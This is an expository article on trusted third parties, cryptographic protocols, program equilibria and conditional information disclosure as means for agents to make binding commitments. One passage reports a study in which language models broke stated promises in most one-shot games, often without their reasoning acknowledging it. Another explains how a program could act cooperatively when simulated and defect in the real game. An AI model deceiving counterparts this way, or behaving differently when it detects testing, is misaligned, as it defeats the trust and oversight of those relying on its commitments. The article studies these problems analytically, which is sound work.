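# Trusted third parties and cryptographic protocols for binding commitments between agents

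## Background: commitments, private information and the ideal third party

A trusted third party is an intermediary that receives private inputs from several parties, computes an agreed function of them, and reveals only the agreed outputs. An auctioneer who opens sealed bids and announces the winner is nearly one. People use such intermediaries because they cannot rely on each other's promises or do not want to show each other what they know, and often for both reasons. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have worked on protocols that replace the intermediary. Game theorists, working mostly separately, have studied what self-interested players could achieve if they could make binding commitments.

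Software agents bring the two lines of work together because a software agent, unlike a human negotiator, can hand over the program that will make its decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that computer systems could become much better than humans at making their workings understandable to one another and at making elaborate conditional commitments. They add that the systems of the time could not yet do this.

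### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the trouble with promises

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of an agreement that the parties don't keep. Two players, Ana and Ben, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

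Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the Rand Corporation, ran an experiment with a game of this shape in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners deciding whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version closer to trade. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Both would rather swap than keep their own caps, but each does better by keeping a cap whatever the other does.

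Ana reasons the same way. If Ben cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So she defects, Ben does too for the same reason, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could gain 2 by switching to defection.

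Talking beforehand would not give Ana and Ben a reason to cooperate. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) studies messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs, and proposes two tests for whether to believe a statement of intent. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when two friends only want to eat together. "I will cooperate" is not self-signaling, because Ana wants Ben to cooperate whatever she plans to do. His cooperation raises her payoff from 1 to 5 if she defects and from 0 to 3 if she cooperates. Nor is it self-committing, because she does better by defecting even if he believes her. Ben would have no reason to cooperate even if he trusted her completely,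 because defecting against a cooperator would give him 5.

Real people do better than this argument predicts. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) cites experiments in which cooperation was fairly common even when the players met only once. Farrell and Rabin suggest that people act as though mutual cooperation carried a psychological reward, so each wants to cooperate if the other does. If so, the numbers in the table are wrong for those people, and they are playing a different, easier game.

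Counting on the same thing in machines would be risky. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes tests in which frontier language models made public announcements and then played one-shot games with fully stated payoffs. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and in games with two actions per player they took individually profitable deviations more than 70% of the time. For most of the broken promises, the models' written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking one. Because the games were stylised and had no later rounds, we can probably infer little from these figures about long relationships, but they do fit cases where nothing except the promise binds an agent.

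### Commitments that depend on the other side

Ana lacks a commitment, a restriction on her own later action that others can rely on. A well-known example comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel. The other driver now knows that the first cannot swerve, and so swerves.

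That trick does not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ben's best reply is to defect whichever action Ana binds herself to, and if she has bound herself to cooperate, she gets 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) states more generally that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. Ana needs to commit to something like "I cooperate if Ben is bound to cooperate, and otherwise I defect". *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to a 1956 article in which Thomas Schelling wrote that a bargainer must commit to "a conditional choice". It then follows the idea through Nigel Howard's 1971 work on the Prisoner's Dilemma to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 let the players submit computer programs that read each other.

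Conditional commitments raise two practical difficulties. First, Ana's condition refers to Ben's commitment and Ben's refers to hers, so someone or something has to evaluate the two together. Second, each side must be able to check what the other has committed to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that this normally means revealing one's strategy or even one's source code, which may be impractical. An intermediary who can look at both commitments without passing them on would help with both.

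### Private information

So far Ana and Ben have known everything about each other's payoffs, but the parties to a deal usually don't. Game theorists call a player's private information its type. Examples include the most a buyer would pay and an army's true strength.

Suppose the seller of a used car would accept 9,000 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 10,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. But if the seller reveals the 9,000 minimum, the buyer will offer exactly that and keep the whole gain, and the buyer has the same reason to hide the 10,000 maximum. The seller therefore asks for 11,000 and the buyer offers 8,000. Each decides that the other is not serious, and they miss a deal worth 1,000 dollars to them jointly.

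Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, for a broad class of such sales, no voluntary and unsubsidised set of rules can both make honesty each side's best policy and ensure that every worthwhile sale goes through. The same problem arises between states, where much more is at stake. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite the political scientist James Fearon, whose 1995 explanations of why rational states go to war include both their inability to commit to a peaceful settlement and their incentive to misrepresent their military strength.

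### The ideal third party

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who wrote early work on smart contracts, asked his readers to picture "the most trustworthy third party imaginable". Szabo (1997), in *The God Protocols*, had in mind a deity on everybody's side who takes in all the inputs, reliably works out the results, and never gossips. Cryptographers use the same figure, minus the theology, as their yardstick. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* describes the common aim of security definitions as a guarantee that running the protocol is "just as good" as giving all inputs to a trusted party. For agents that submit programs, the procedure looks like this:

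1. The parties settle in advance what the third party will compute and who will receive which output.
2. Each party privately sends in its program and its private input. The rules also have to cover a party that sends nothing. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, handle this with a special symbol for a missing input, so that the function still has a defined result.
3. Submissions close. The third party runs the programs together and gives each program whatever access to the others the agreement allows.
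4. Each party receives its own output and nothing else. In an auction, for instance, only the auctioneer and the winner need to hear the result.
5. The third party erases the programs, the inputs and all intermediate results.

Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a program that cooperates if the other program has the same text and defects otherwise. The third party finds that the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Ben instead submits a program that always defects, Ana's program also defects, and he gets 1 rather than 3.

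For this to work the third party must deliver four things: correct execution, secrecy, no change after submission, and a result that takes effect.

Correct execution means that the outputs come from the submitted programs and inputs. A corrupt operator could run Ana's program as though Ben had submitted the matching text, then enter a defection on Ben's behalf. Ben would gain 2 from this, so he would pay a bribe of up to 2 for it.

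Secrecy means that a party learns nothing beyond what it can work out from its own input and output. Suppose the car buyer and the seller agree that the price will be the midpoint of their limits, and both submit their true limits to the third party. If the price is 9,500, the buyer, whose limit is 10,000, can compute that the seller's is 9,000. Secrecy still holds, because the buyer learned this from the agreed output and not from a leak by the third party. Parties who want to prevent this have to agree on a different output.

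The ban on changes after submission matters most when one party might see something of the others' inputs first. A bidder who glimpses a rival's sealed bid and can still revise their own can win by a dollar. Cryptographers have a tool for this that is, confusingly, also called a commitment. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes it as a two-phase procedure. A sender first sends a message that fixes a bit (a 0 or a 1) without giving the receiver any information about it, and later reveals the bit in a way that guarantees it is the original one. This works like a sealed envelope, which fixes what Ana wrote but not what she does next. She can seal the word "cooperate", open the envelope in front of everyone and then defect, whereas a game theorist's commitment would restrict her later action.

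The last requirement is that the result take effect, which is easy to overlook because the computation already seems finished. If the third party merely announces "both cooperate" and leaves the actions to the players, Ana can still get 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates, so the players face the original game again. Advice alone does help in some games. In chicken, a third party that privately recommends an action to each driver can raise both drivers' payoffs, because each does best by following the recommendation if the other does too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is better whatever the other player does, so each player does better by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate.

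The third party must therefore control something outside the computation. It could make the moves itself, or hold a deposit from each player that a defector forfeits. Any deposit above 2 would be enough here, since 5 minus the deposit is then less than 3. Szabo thought that a mathematical intermediary could in principle handle the negotiation of any contract whose rules the parties can specify, but could enforce performance only when it happens inside the computation. For everything else he proposed tamper-proof logs, which let chosen arbitrators check afterwards what the parties had done.

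### Strategic and protocol deviation

A party can cheat in two ways. In a strategic deviation, it submits a different program or input from the one the agreement calls for, and the third party runs it. In a protocol deviation, it breaks the rules of the computation, for example by sending false messages or stopping early.

With an ideal third party, each party sends one message and receives one back, so it can choose only whether to take part and what to send. Dodis and Rabin stress that even in this setting, a faulty party can substitute another input for its true one. Deviating from the protocol becomes a serious concern once the parties replace the ideal third party with messages among themselves.

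The claim that "a deviating party learns nothing" has two meanings. In the cryptographic sense, a party that deviates from the protocol in any way learns no more than it could have learned by choosing an input and receiving the corresponding output from an ideal third party. It may well still receive that output.

The claim is much stronger when applied to strategic deviation, and cryptography alone does not make it true. In the car example, suppose the agreed output is only whether the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's. A buyer with no intention of buying can enter 9,100, get the answer "yes", and learn that the seller's number is 9,100 or lower, all without breaking any rule of the computation. If the seller allowed ten runs with the same number, the buyer could narrow a range of 10,000 dollars to about ten. To keep a strategic deviator from learning private information,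 the parties have to build the protection into the programs they submit. DiGiovanni and Clifton do this with programs that disclose a player's type only to players who submitted the agreed program, and that punish anyone else without disclosing it to them.

Lying about one's type is also a strategic deviation, and perfect secrecy does not remove the incentive to do it. Under the midpoint rule, the buyer saves 300 dollars by entering 9,400 instead of the true 10,000, provided the seller is honest. If the seller also lies and enters 9,600, the third party correctly reports that there is no deal. Szabo conceded that problems that are hard even with a trusted intermediary stay hard when a protocol replaces the intermediary.

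Cryptography and game theory have roughly split the work between faithful execution and incentives. As Dodis and Rabin describe it, cryptographers sort parties into honest ones, who follow instructions for no stated reason, and malicious ones, who may do anything, and they leave punishment out of the model. Game theorists assume that everyone is self-interested and make punishment central. A proof that a protocol is secure therefore does not show that anyone would want to submit the agreed program to it, while proofs that a set of programs is an equilibrium usually assume that something will run them faithfully.

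### Where such a party could come from

Nobody has Szabo's deity to call on. There are four main substitutes:

- An institution, such as an escrow agent or a clearing house, which the parties trust because of its reputation and its legal liability.
- Secure multiparty computation (MPC), a cryptographic protocol by which the parties compute the function among themselves and learn nothing beyond its output.
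- A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that hides and protects the code and data running in it.
- A smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met.

An institution is the familiar choice of third party, but *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* argues that assuming a trusted party causes most of the costs and risks in a security protocol. Each technical substitute does only part of the third party's job. MPC and TEEs can keep an input secret but do not by themselves move money. A smart contract can move money, but on an ordinary public ledger everyone can see it do so.

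## A third party that runs submitted programs

Suppose Ana and Ben have found a perfect third party and only need to decide what to ask of it. They could have it run their programs and let each program read the other. Or they could tell it only whether each of them wants it to act on their behalf. Either is enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player writes a program in an agreed language, and a shared computer runs them all. Each program can also read the others, because a program is both a set of instructions and a file, as John von Neumann pointed out in the 1940s. In the paper's example, two programmers decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would rather use the other's space and keep their own closed.

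Tennenholtz has both players submit the copy-matching program that Ana and Ben used earlier, which cooperates only if the other player's program has the same text. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this program "Cooperate with Copies" in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) and traces it to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee.

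If Ana submits this program and Ben submits any other text, her program defects and he gets at most 1, so he can't do better than submitting a copy of hers. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

Mutual cooperation is not the only program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by replacing only their own. Some equilibria favor one player. For example, Ana and Ben could both submit a text under which Ana always cooperates, Ben cooperates half the time, and each side defects if the other's text differs. Ben then gets 4 on average and Ana gets 1.5, which she accepts because submitting a different text would get her at most 1.

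Tennenholtz proved a general version for any number of players. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. In Ana and Ben's game it is 1 for each. Any outcome that the players can produce by randomising independently is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided it gives everyone at least their threat point. The program contains a table listing each player's agreed action and, for every possible deviator, the punishment that each other player should carry out. It compares the submitted texts with its own one at a time, and if one differs, it carries out its share of the punishment for that player. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it. In a repeated game the punishment comes in later rounds, whereas here the programs carry it out in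 the same round as the deviation.

The operator of the shared computer has to run each program as written and give it the true texts of the others. The operator also needs a rule for programs that are faulty or never finish. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so that every program halts, and assumes a large penalty for the owner of a malformed program. Oesterheld counts a program that never halts as defecting, which in practice would require a time limit.

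In Tennenholtz's account, the computer only works out which actions the programs select, and those actions determine the payoffs. He does not require the operator to carry out the actions, so the problem of making the result take effect remains.

### Conditions that refer to each other

The copy-matching program avoids a problem with many conditional promises, which can fail to determine a single outcome when combined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor's price by 50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each price would have to be 50 dollars below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Ana commits to matching Ben's action and Ben commits to doing the opposite of hers, no outcome satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation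 and mutual defection each satisfy the commitments, and nothing selects between them.

The solution is to let a commitment depend on the other player's commitment but not on the action that results from it. Each player picks a device from a list, and a fixed table gives each device's action against every device the other player could have picked, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome. The copy-matching program works the same way, because it can compare two texts without first finding out what the other program will do.

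Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching. A spouse may also act without a lawyer, in which case the other spouse's lawyer cannot react to that spouse's private intentions. Kalai and colleagues call a list of devices voluntary if it gives both players this option.

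Their theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many actions in which the players know each other's payoffs. For every such game there is a voluntary list of devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each at least their threat point. This includes outcomes that need a joint lottery, which Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out. One of their examples shows the difference:

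| | Ben fights | Ben relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Ana relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best even split is to toss a coin to decide who fights, which gives each player 5 on average. Without a shared coin, the players sometimes both fight or both relinquish. If each fights with probability p, each gets 10p(1 − p) + 2p² on average, which reaches its maximum of 3.125 at p = 5/8.

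Kalai and colleagues use the devices to flip the coin. Each player's device specifies three things: a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same lottery, the rule adds the two numbers and drops the whole part. For example, the lottery might have Ana fight if the remainder is below one half and Ben fight otherwise. If Ana picks 0.7 and Ben picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the remainder is 0.3, and Ana fights. As long as Ana picks her number uniformly at random, the remainder is also uniformly random, whatever number Ben picks. If Ben specifies a different lottery, Ana falls back to fighting, and he gets at most 2.

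Ben must not see Ana's number before he chooses his own. If he knew she had picked 0.7, he could pick 0.9 and win. A third party that takes sealed submissions prevents this. For a similar contract, Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic substitute in which each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell whether the number has two or three prime factors until the player reveals them.

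The theorem extends to more than two players if the punishers can coordinate their randomisation. It shows only what is possible, since Kalai and colleagues treat the devices as mathematical constructs and leave open who would build them. They also point out that having many equilibria makes it hard for the players to settle on the same one without talking. Cheap talk, which was useless in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, can help here. "I will submit this text" is a self-committing message, because if Ben believes it and submits the same text, Ana does best by submitting it too.

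### A mediator that knows only who has delegated

A third party that reads no programs can be enough for Ana and Ben. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) study mediators, which are reliable parties that offer to play on the players' behalf and follow a rule fixed in advance. A mediator cannot force anyone to accept, and a player who declines chooses their own action. In the simplest case, the mediator knows only which players have accepted.

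For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player now has three options:

| | Ben delegates | Ben cooperates himself | Ben defects himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana delegates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ana cooperates herself | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects herself | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In every column, delegating gives Ana at least as much as either alternative, so she can delegate without guessing what Ben will do. Submitting the copy-matching program is not always her best choice, because if Ben submits a copy-matcher with slightly different wording, she would have done better to submit his version. The mediator avoids this problem because its rule is already fixed and the players only choose whether to delegate. However, the mediator needs the power to act for those who delegate, which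 Tennenholtz's shared computer does not have.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in deviations by groups. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who deviates alone, while a strong equilibrium also rules out joint deviations from which every member of the group gains. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a strong equilibrium, since Ana and Ben both gain if they switch to cooperation together. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that strong equilibria rarely exist.

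A three-player game shows what a mediator can add. Each player may pay 10 dollars into a common fund, and each payment returns 4 dollars to every player, including the payer. Paying costs a player a net 6 dollars, so nobody pays in the only Nash equilibrium. But if all three pay, each gains 2 dollars, so this equilibrium is not strong, and the game has no strong equilibrium.

A mediator could pay on behalf of all three players if they all delegate, and on behalf of nobody otherwise. A player who then drops out alone gets at most 0 instead of 2. If two drop out together, they get 0 each if neither pays and lose 2 each if both pay. If only one of them pays, that player loses 6. All three together cannot improve on 2 each, because every payment raises the total payoff and all three payments are already being made. Universal delegation is therefore a strong mediated equilibrium, meaning that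 no group of players can all gain by departing from it together.

The mediator's rule for groups matters. If the mediator withheld payment only when exactly one player was missing, no player would gain by leaving alone, but two who left together would get 4 each from the payment the mediator still made for the third.

Mediators cannot protect every agreement against coalitions. If three players divide a sum of money by majority vote, some pair can always do better by splitting the whole sum between themselves, and a mediator that casts only the third player's vote cannot stop them.

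### Copying behaviour instead of text

In a program game, the players need to agree on a text down to the last character. If Ben's file has one extra blank line, the two copy-matching programs defect against each other and both players get 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a similar objection by the economists Peters and Szentes that the devices in Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem cooperate only with the exact devices used in the equilibrium.

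Ana's program could more sensibly base its decision on what Ben's program does. The obvious way to find out is to run Ben's program. But if Ben's program works the same way, it runs Ana's, which runs Ben's again, and neither ever reaches a decision.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple repair:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate outright.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do whatever it does.

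Suppose that both players submit this program with e = 0.1. Ana's program usually runs Ben's, which usually runs Ana's, and so on, but each program has a one in ten chance of cooperating without running the other. On average the chain is 10 programs long, the chance that it exceeds 50 is about one in 200, and the probability that it never ends is zero. The last program cooperates, the one that called it copies this, and so on back up the chain, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

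If Ben submits a program that always defects, Ana's program cooperates with probability e and defects otherwise. Ben gets 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e on average, which is less than 3 whenever e is below one half. At e = 0.1, he averages 1.4 and Ana averages 0.9, which is 0.1 less than she would get by always defecting against him.

Ben might also try defecting only some of the time. Whatever program he submits, it cooperates against Ana's with some probability q. Ana's program simulates it in a fresh run and therefore cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. Multiplying out the four payoffs gives Ben

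1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q².

For e up to one third, this is highest at q = 1, so Ben does best by always cooperating. Above one third, he can do better by sometimes defecting. At e = 0.4, a program that always defects gets only 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02. So the limit on e is one third for Ana and Ben's payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses a game in which defecting against a cooperator pays 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to two thirds.

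Another kind of program cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

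Oesterheld's note shows that his simulating program and three kinds of proof-based program all cooperate with one another, provided their settings are compatible. The copy-matching program defects against all four. Because the four newer programs were designed in quite different ways, this is fairly good evidence that they are less brittle than the copy-matching program. One of the proof-based programs also defects against opponents that cooperate unconditionally. Oesterheld's simulating program cooperates with those opponents, so it misses the payoff of 5 it would get by defecting.

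With three or more players, the simulation may never end. Suppose Ana's program has to run both Ben's and a third player's, and each of theirs has to run the other two. At e = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process has only a one in nine chance of ever ending. It is certain to end only if e is at least one half, which is far too generous in a game like Ana and Ben's. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prove a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of randomness. If all runs at the same depth use the same random number, for instance, they can all stop together. A third party could easily supply these numbers. Cooper and colleagues also show that without shared randomness, simulating programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

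### Why not simply publish the code?

Ana and Ben could try this without an intermediary by showing each other their source code, but Ana's code may reveal the least she would accept. Suppose her program accepts any deal worth at least 1.5 to her. If Ben reads it before he writes his own, he can propose the lopsided deal that gives him 4. If he has to propose a deal without seeing her code, he may ask for too much and end up with 1, so he has a reason to ask for less.

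A third party can let Ben's program read Ana's without showing Ana's program to Ben. The third party has to restrict what Ben's program can return, because otherwise it could return the full text of Ana's. If it can return only "cooperate" or "defect", Ben learns at most one bit about Ana's code from its output, in addition to what he learns from her program's action. The third party should also hide the running time, since a program could use it to send information.

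Programs that simulate each other don't need to read each other's code. Ana's program can query the third party about how Ben's would act against it, and the third party can run Ben's program and return the answer. This could matter for AI systems, which can be run without being understood and whose code may explain little about their behaviour. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that systems trained by current methods will be transparent enough for others to verify their intentions by inspecting their internals. She points out that the nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and that researchers still cannot explain most of what they do despite years of work.

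Simulation works only if the program behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. If Ben's program could detect which was which, it could cooperate whenever Ana's program tested it and then defect in the real game. Ana's program would always cooperate, and Ben would get 5. The third party therefore has to give the program the same inputs in both cases, with nothing to indicate which run is the real game.

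## Revealing private information only to parties that keep the agreement

So far, Ana and Ben's programs have only had to choose an action, because both players knew each other's payoffs. If the players have private types, a program must also choose who learns its owner's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton study commitment devices that do both. Each device takes the other players' submitted devices as input, then selects an action and chooses, separately for each other player, whether to disclose its owner's type.

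A simpler idea is to let everyone disclose whatever they like before play. The usual argument for this is what economists call unraveling. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the seller with the best goods does so. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has something worse, so the seller with the second-best goods also gains by proving quality, and so on down to the worst. Real people often don't follow this chain to the end. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) cites experiments in which senders frequently withheld unfavorable information and receivers were too optimistic about what they had not seen. Even perfectly rational players may stay silent if the evidence that proves their strength also exposes them to harm.

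### An inspection that a strong country refuses

In an earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) analyse a war in which this happens. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner takes the whole territory, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong, and country 1 thinks the chance of this is 0.2.

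A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 therefore has two sensible offers. If it offers 0.6, country 2 accepts whatever its strength, and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, only a weak country 2 accepts. Country 2 is weak with probability 0.8, in which case country 1 keeps 0.8. Otherwise country 1 gets 0.2 from a war it will probably lose, so the low offer gives it 0.68 on average. It therefore makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 1 would make the high offer only if it thought the chance of a strong army was above two thirds.

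If the countries go to war, country 1 gets 0.2 and country 2 gets 0.6. The war destroys the remaining 0.2, which both would have preferred to share.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to see how strong it is. But it has a weak point in one of two places, and anyone who inspects the army will find out where. Country 1 can make a sneak attack there whether or not the countries go to war. Suppose a successful attack lowers country 2's payoff by another 0.3 and raises country 1's by 0.15. An attack on the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by more than 0.15, so it does not attack on a 50–50 guess. If a strong country 2 lets the inspectors in, country 1 offers 0.6, country 2 accepts, and country 1 then attacks the weak point. Country 2 ends up with 0.3, half of what it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

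With conditional disclosure, country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits it to an agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. Suppose the split gives country 2 0.65 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The outcomes for a strong country 2 are then:

| What a strong country 2 does | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing and fights | 0.2 | 0.6 |
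| Discloses freely, accepts 0.6 and suffers an attack | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Discloses on condition of the split and no attack | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The last row adds up to 1, so the agreement saves the whole 0.2. Country 1's average across both types rises from 0.68 to 0.71, and a weak country 2 is no worse off than before.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use a different split, in which country 2's share equals its chance of winning, either 0.7 or 0.3. This also prevents the war, but country 1 now gives a weak country 2 a larger share than it had to before. Country 1's average falls to 0.62, so it would prefer that the devices did not exist. The split is still an equilibrium, because country 2 can use its device to threaten to reject every other offer, which would leave country 1 with 0.52.

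None of this would be necessary if country 2 could prove its strength without showing its weak point. A strong country 2 could then do so and get an offer of 0.6, and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. (With these numbers a strong country 2 gets 0.6 either way, so it would need a slightly better offer to have a reason to disclose.) DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may lack this option. If an agent can prove something about itself only by handing over its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated parts, it may also reveal something that others can exploit.

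### Which agreements the devices can support

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe exactly which payoffs players can reach in equilibrium with such devices. Let t be the list of all players' types, t_j player j's type, and t_−j everyone else's types. Let x_j(t_j) be player j's average payoff when its type is t_j.

Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan produces them. A plan m assigns a combination of actions, or a lottery over combinations, to every possible t. Each player's payoff is an average over the types that the others might have:

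x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t, m(t)) | t_j].

Payoffs are interim individually rational if every player gets at least as much as the others could hold it to. "Interim" refers to the moment at which players know their own types but not each other's. For each player j there must be a punishment r, which the others can base on their own types but not on j's, such that

x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a of E[u_j(t, a, r(t_−j)) | t_j]

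for every type t_j, where a is any action open to player j. In the war example, country 2 can punish country 1 by rejecting all offers. Country 1 then gets 0.6 from war with a weak country 2 and 0.2 from war with a strong one, so it must get at least 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 from any agreement.

The folk theorem of DiGiovanni and Clifton is that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are both feasible and interim individually rational. To reach any such payoffs, all players submit a device with these rules:

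1. If every other player has submitted the agreed device, disclose the owner's type to all of them and play the owner's part of the plan.
2. Otherwise, disclose only to those who have submitted the agreed device, and carry out the owner's part of the punishment.

Like those of Kalai and colleagues, these devices avoid circular conditions by checking which devices the others have submitted rather than what those devices will do. They also all see the same random signal, so they can carry out lotteries together. Any public source of randomness could provide this signal.

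Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third player, Carla, have agreed on a plan, and Ben submits a different device. Ana's and Carla's devices still disclose their types to each other, so they can carry out a punishment that depends on both types, while Ben's device has to act without receiving either type. Because the plan's payoffs are interim individually rational, Ben can get no more on average than he would have got from the plan. The same punishment works for every type Ben could have, so Ana and Carla don't need to learn his. Conversely, if the plan gave a player less than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to, that player would submit a different device and get more.

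DiGiovanni and Clifton also write that the theorem covers all efficient payoffs, meaning those where nobody can gain without someone else losing, but it covers only those that are interim individually rational. For example, giving country 1 the entire territory is efficient, but a strong country 2 would rather fight.

The punishment may fail if the deviator knows the others' types. Under the split that gives country 1 an average of 0.62, breaking the agreement leads to war, which gives it an average of 0.52. But if country 2's device disclosed its type before checking what country 1 had submitted, country 1 could submit a different device, learn where the weak point is, and attack it during the war. Country 1 would then gain by breaking the agreement, because it would get 0.52 + 0.15 = 0.67. DiGiovanni and Clifton find this flaw in earlier devices by Peters and Szentes, which disclose unconditionally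 and so can support fewer agreements.

The commitments also have to bind before anyone discloses private information. *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* (2015) examines games where one player has private information and both players must still approve the outcome after that player has sent its signal. It shows that without further assumptions, such an outcome may not exist. In the war example, if country 1 had promised 0.3 to a weak country 2, it would want to cut the offer to 0.2 as soon as the inspectors reported back.

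Players may fail to reach a good agreement even when one exists. Suppose country 1's device always makes the low offer, and country 2's device never discloses, and fights if its army is strong. Neither country gains by changing its own device alone, so the war remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a similar result for two-player program games. Every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise is also an equilibrium between programs, however much the programs can see of each other.

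### What proof of type adds to commitment

The theorem extends an earlier one in which players can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types. For that case, Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that the equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, interim individually rational and also incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility means that no player would do better if the plan treated it as a different type:

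x_j(t_j) ≥ E[u_j(t, m(s_j, t_−j)) | t_j] for every other type s_j.

The agreement between the two countries fails this condition, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.65 instead of 0.2. Without proof, a plan that always keeps the peace has to give both types of country 2 the same share. A strong country 2 would not accept less than 0.6, unless country 1 threatened to attack one of the two places blindly. That leaves country 1 with 0.4 at most, but it can get 0.52 by always fighting. So without such a threat, no plan within Forges's limits rules out war.

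With proof, a weak country 2 can't claim to be strong. It can refuse to disclose, but then its device doesn't match the agreed one, and country 1's device punishes it. Likewise, if the buyer and seller of the used car can prove their limits, their agreement no longer has to give them a reason to be honest, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply. They can agree on the midpoint of those limits whenever a sale is worthwhile.

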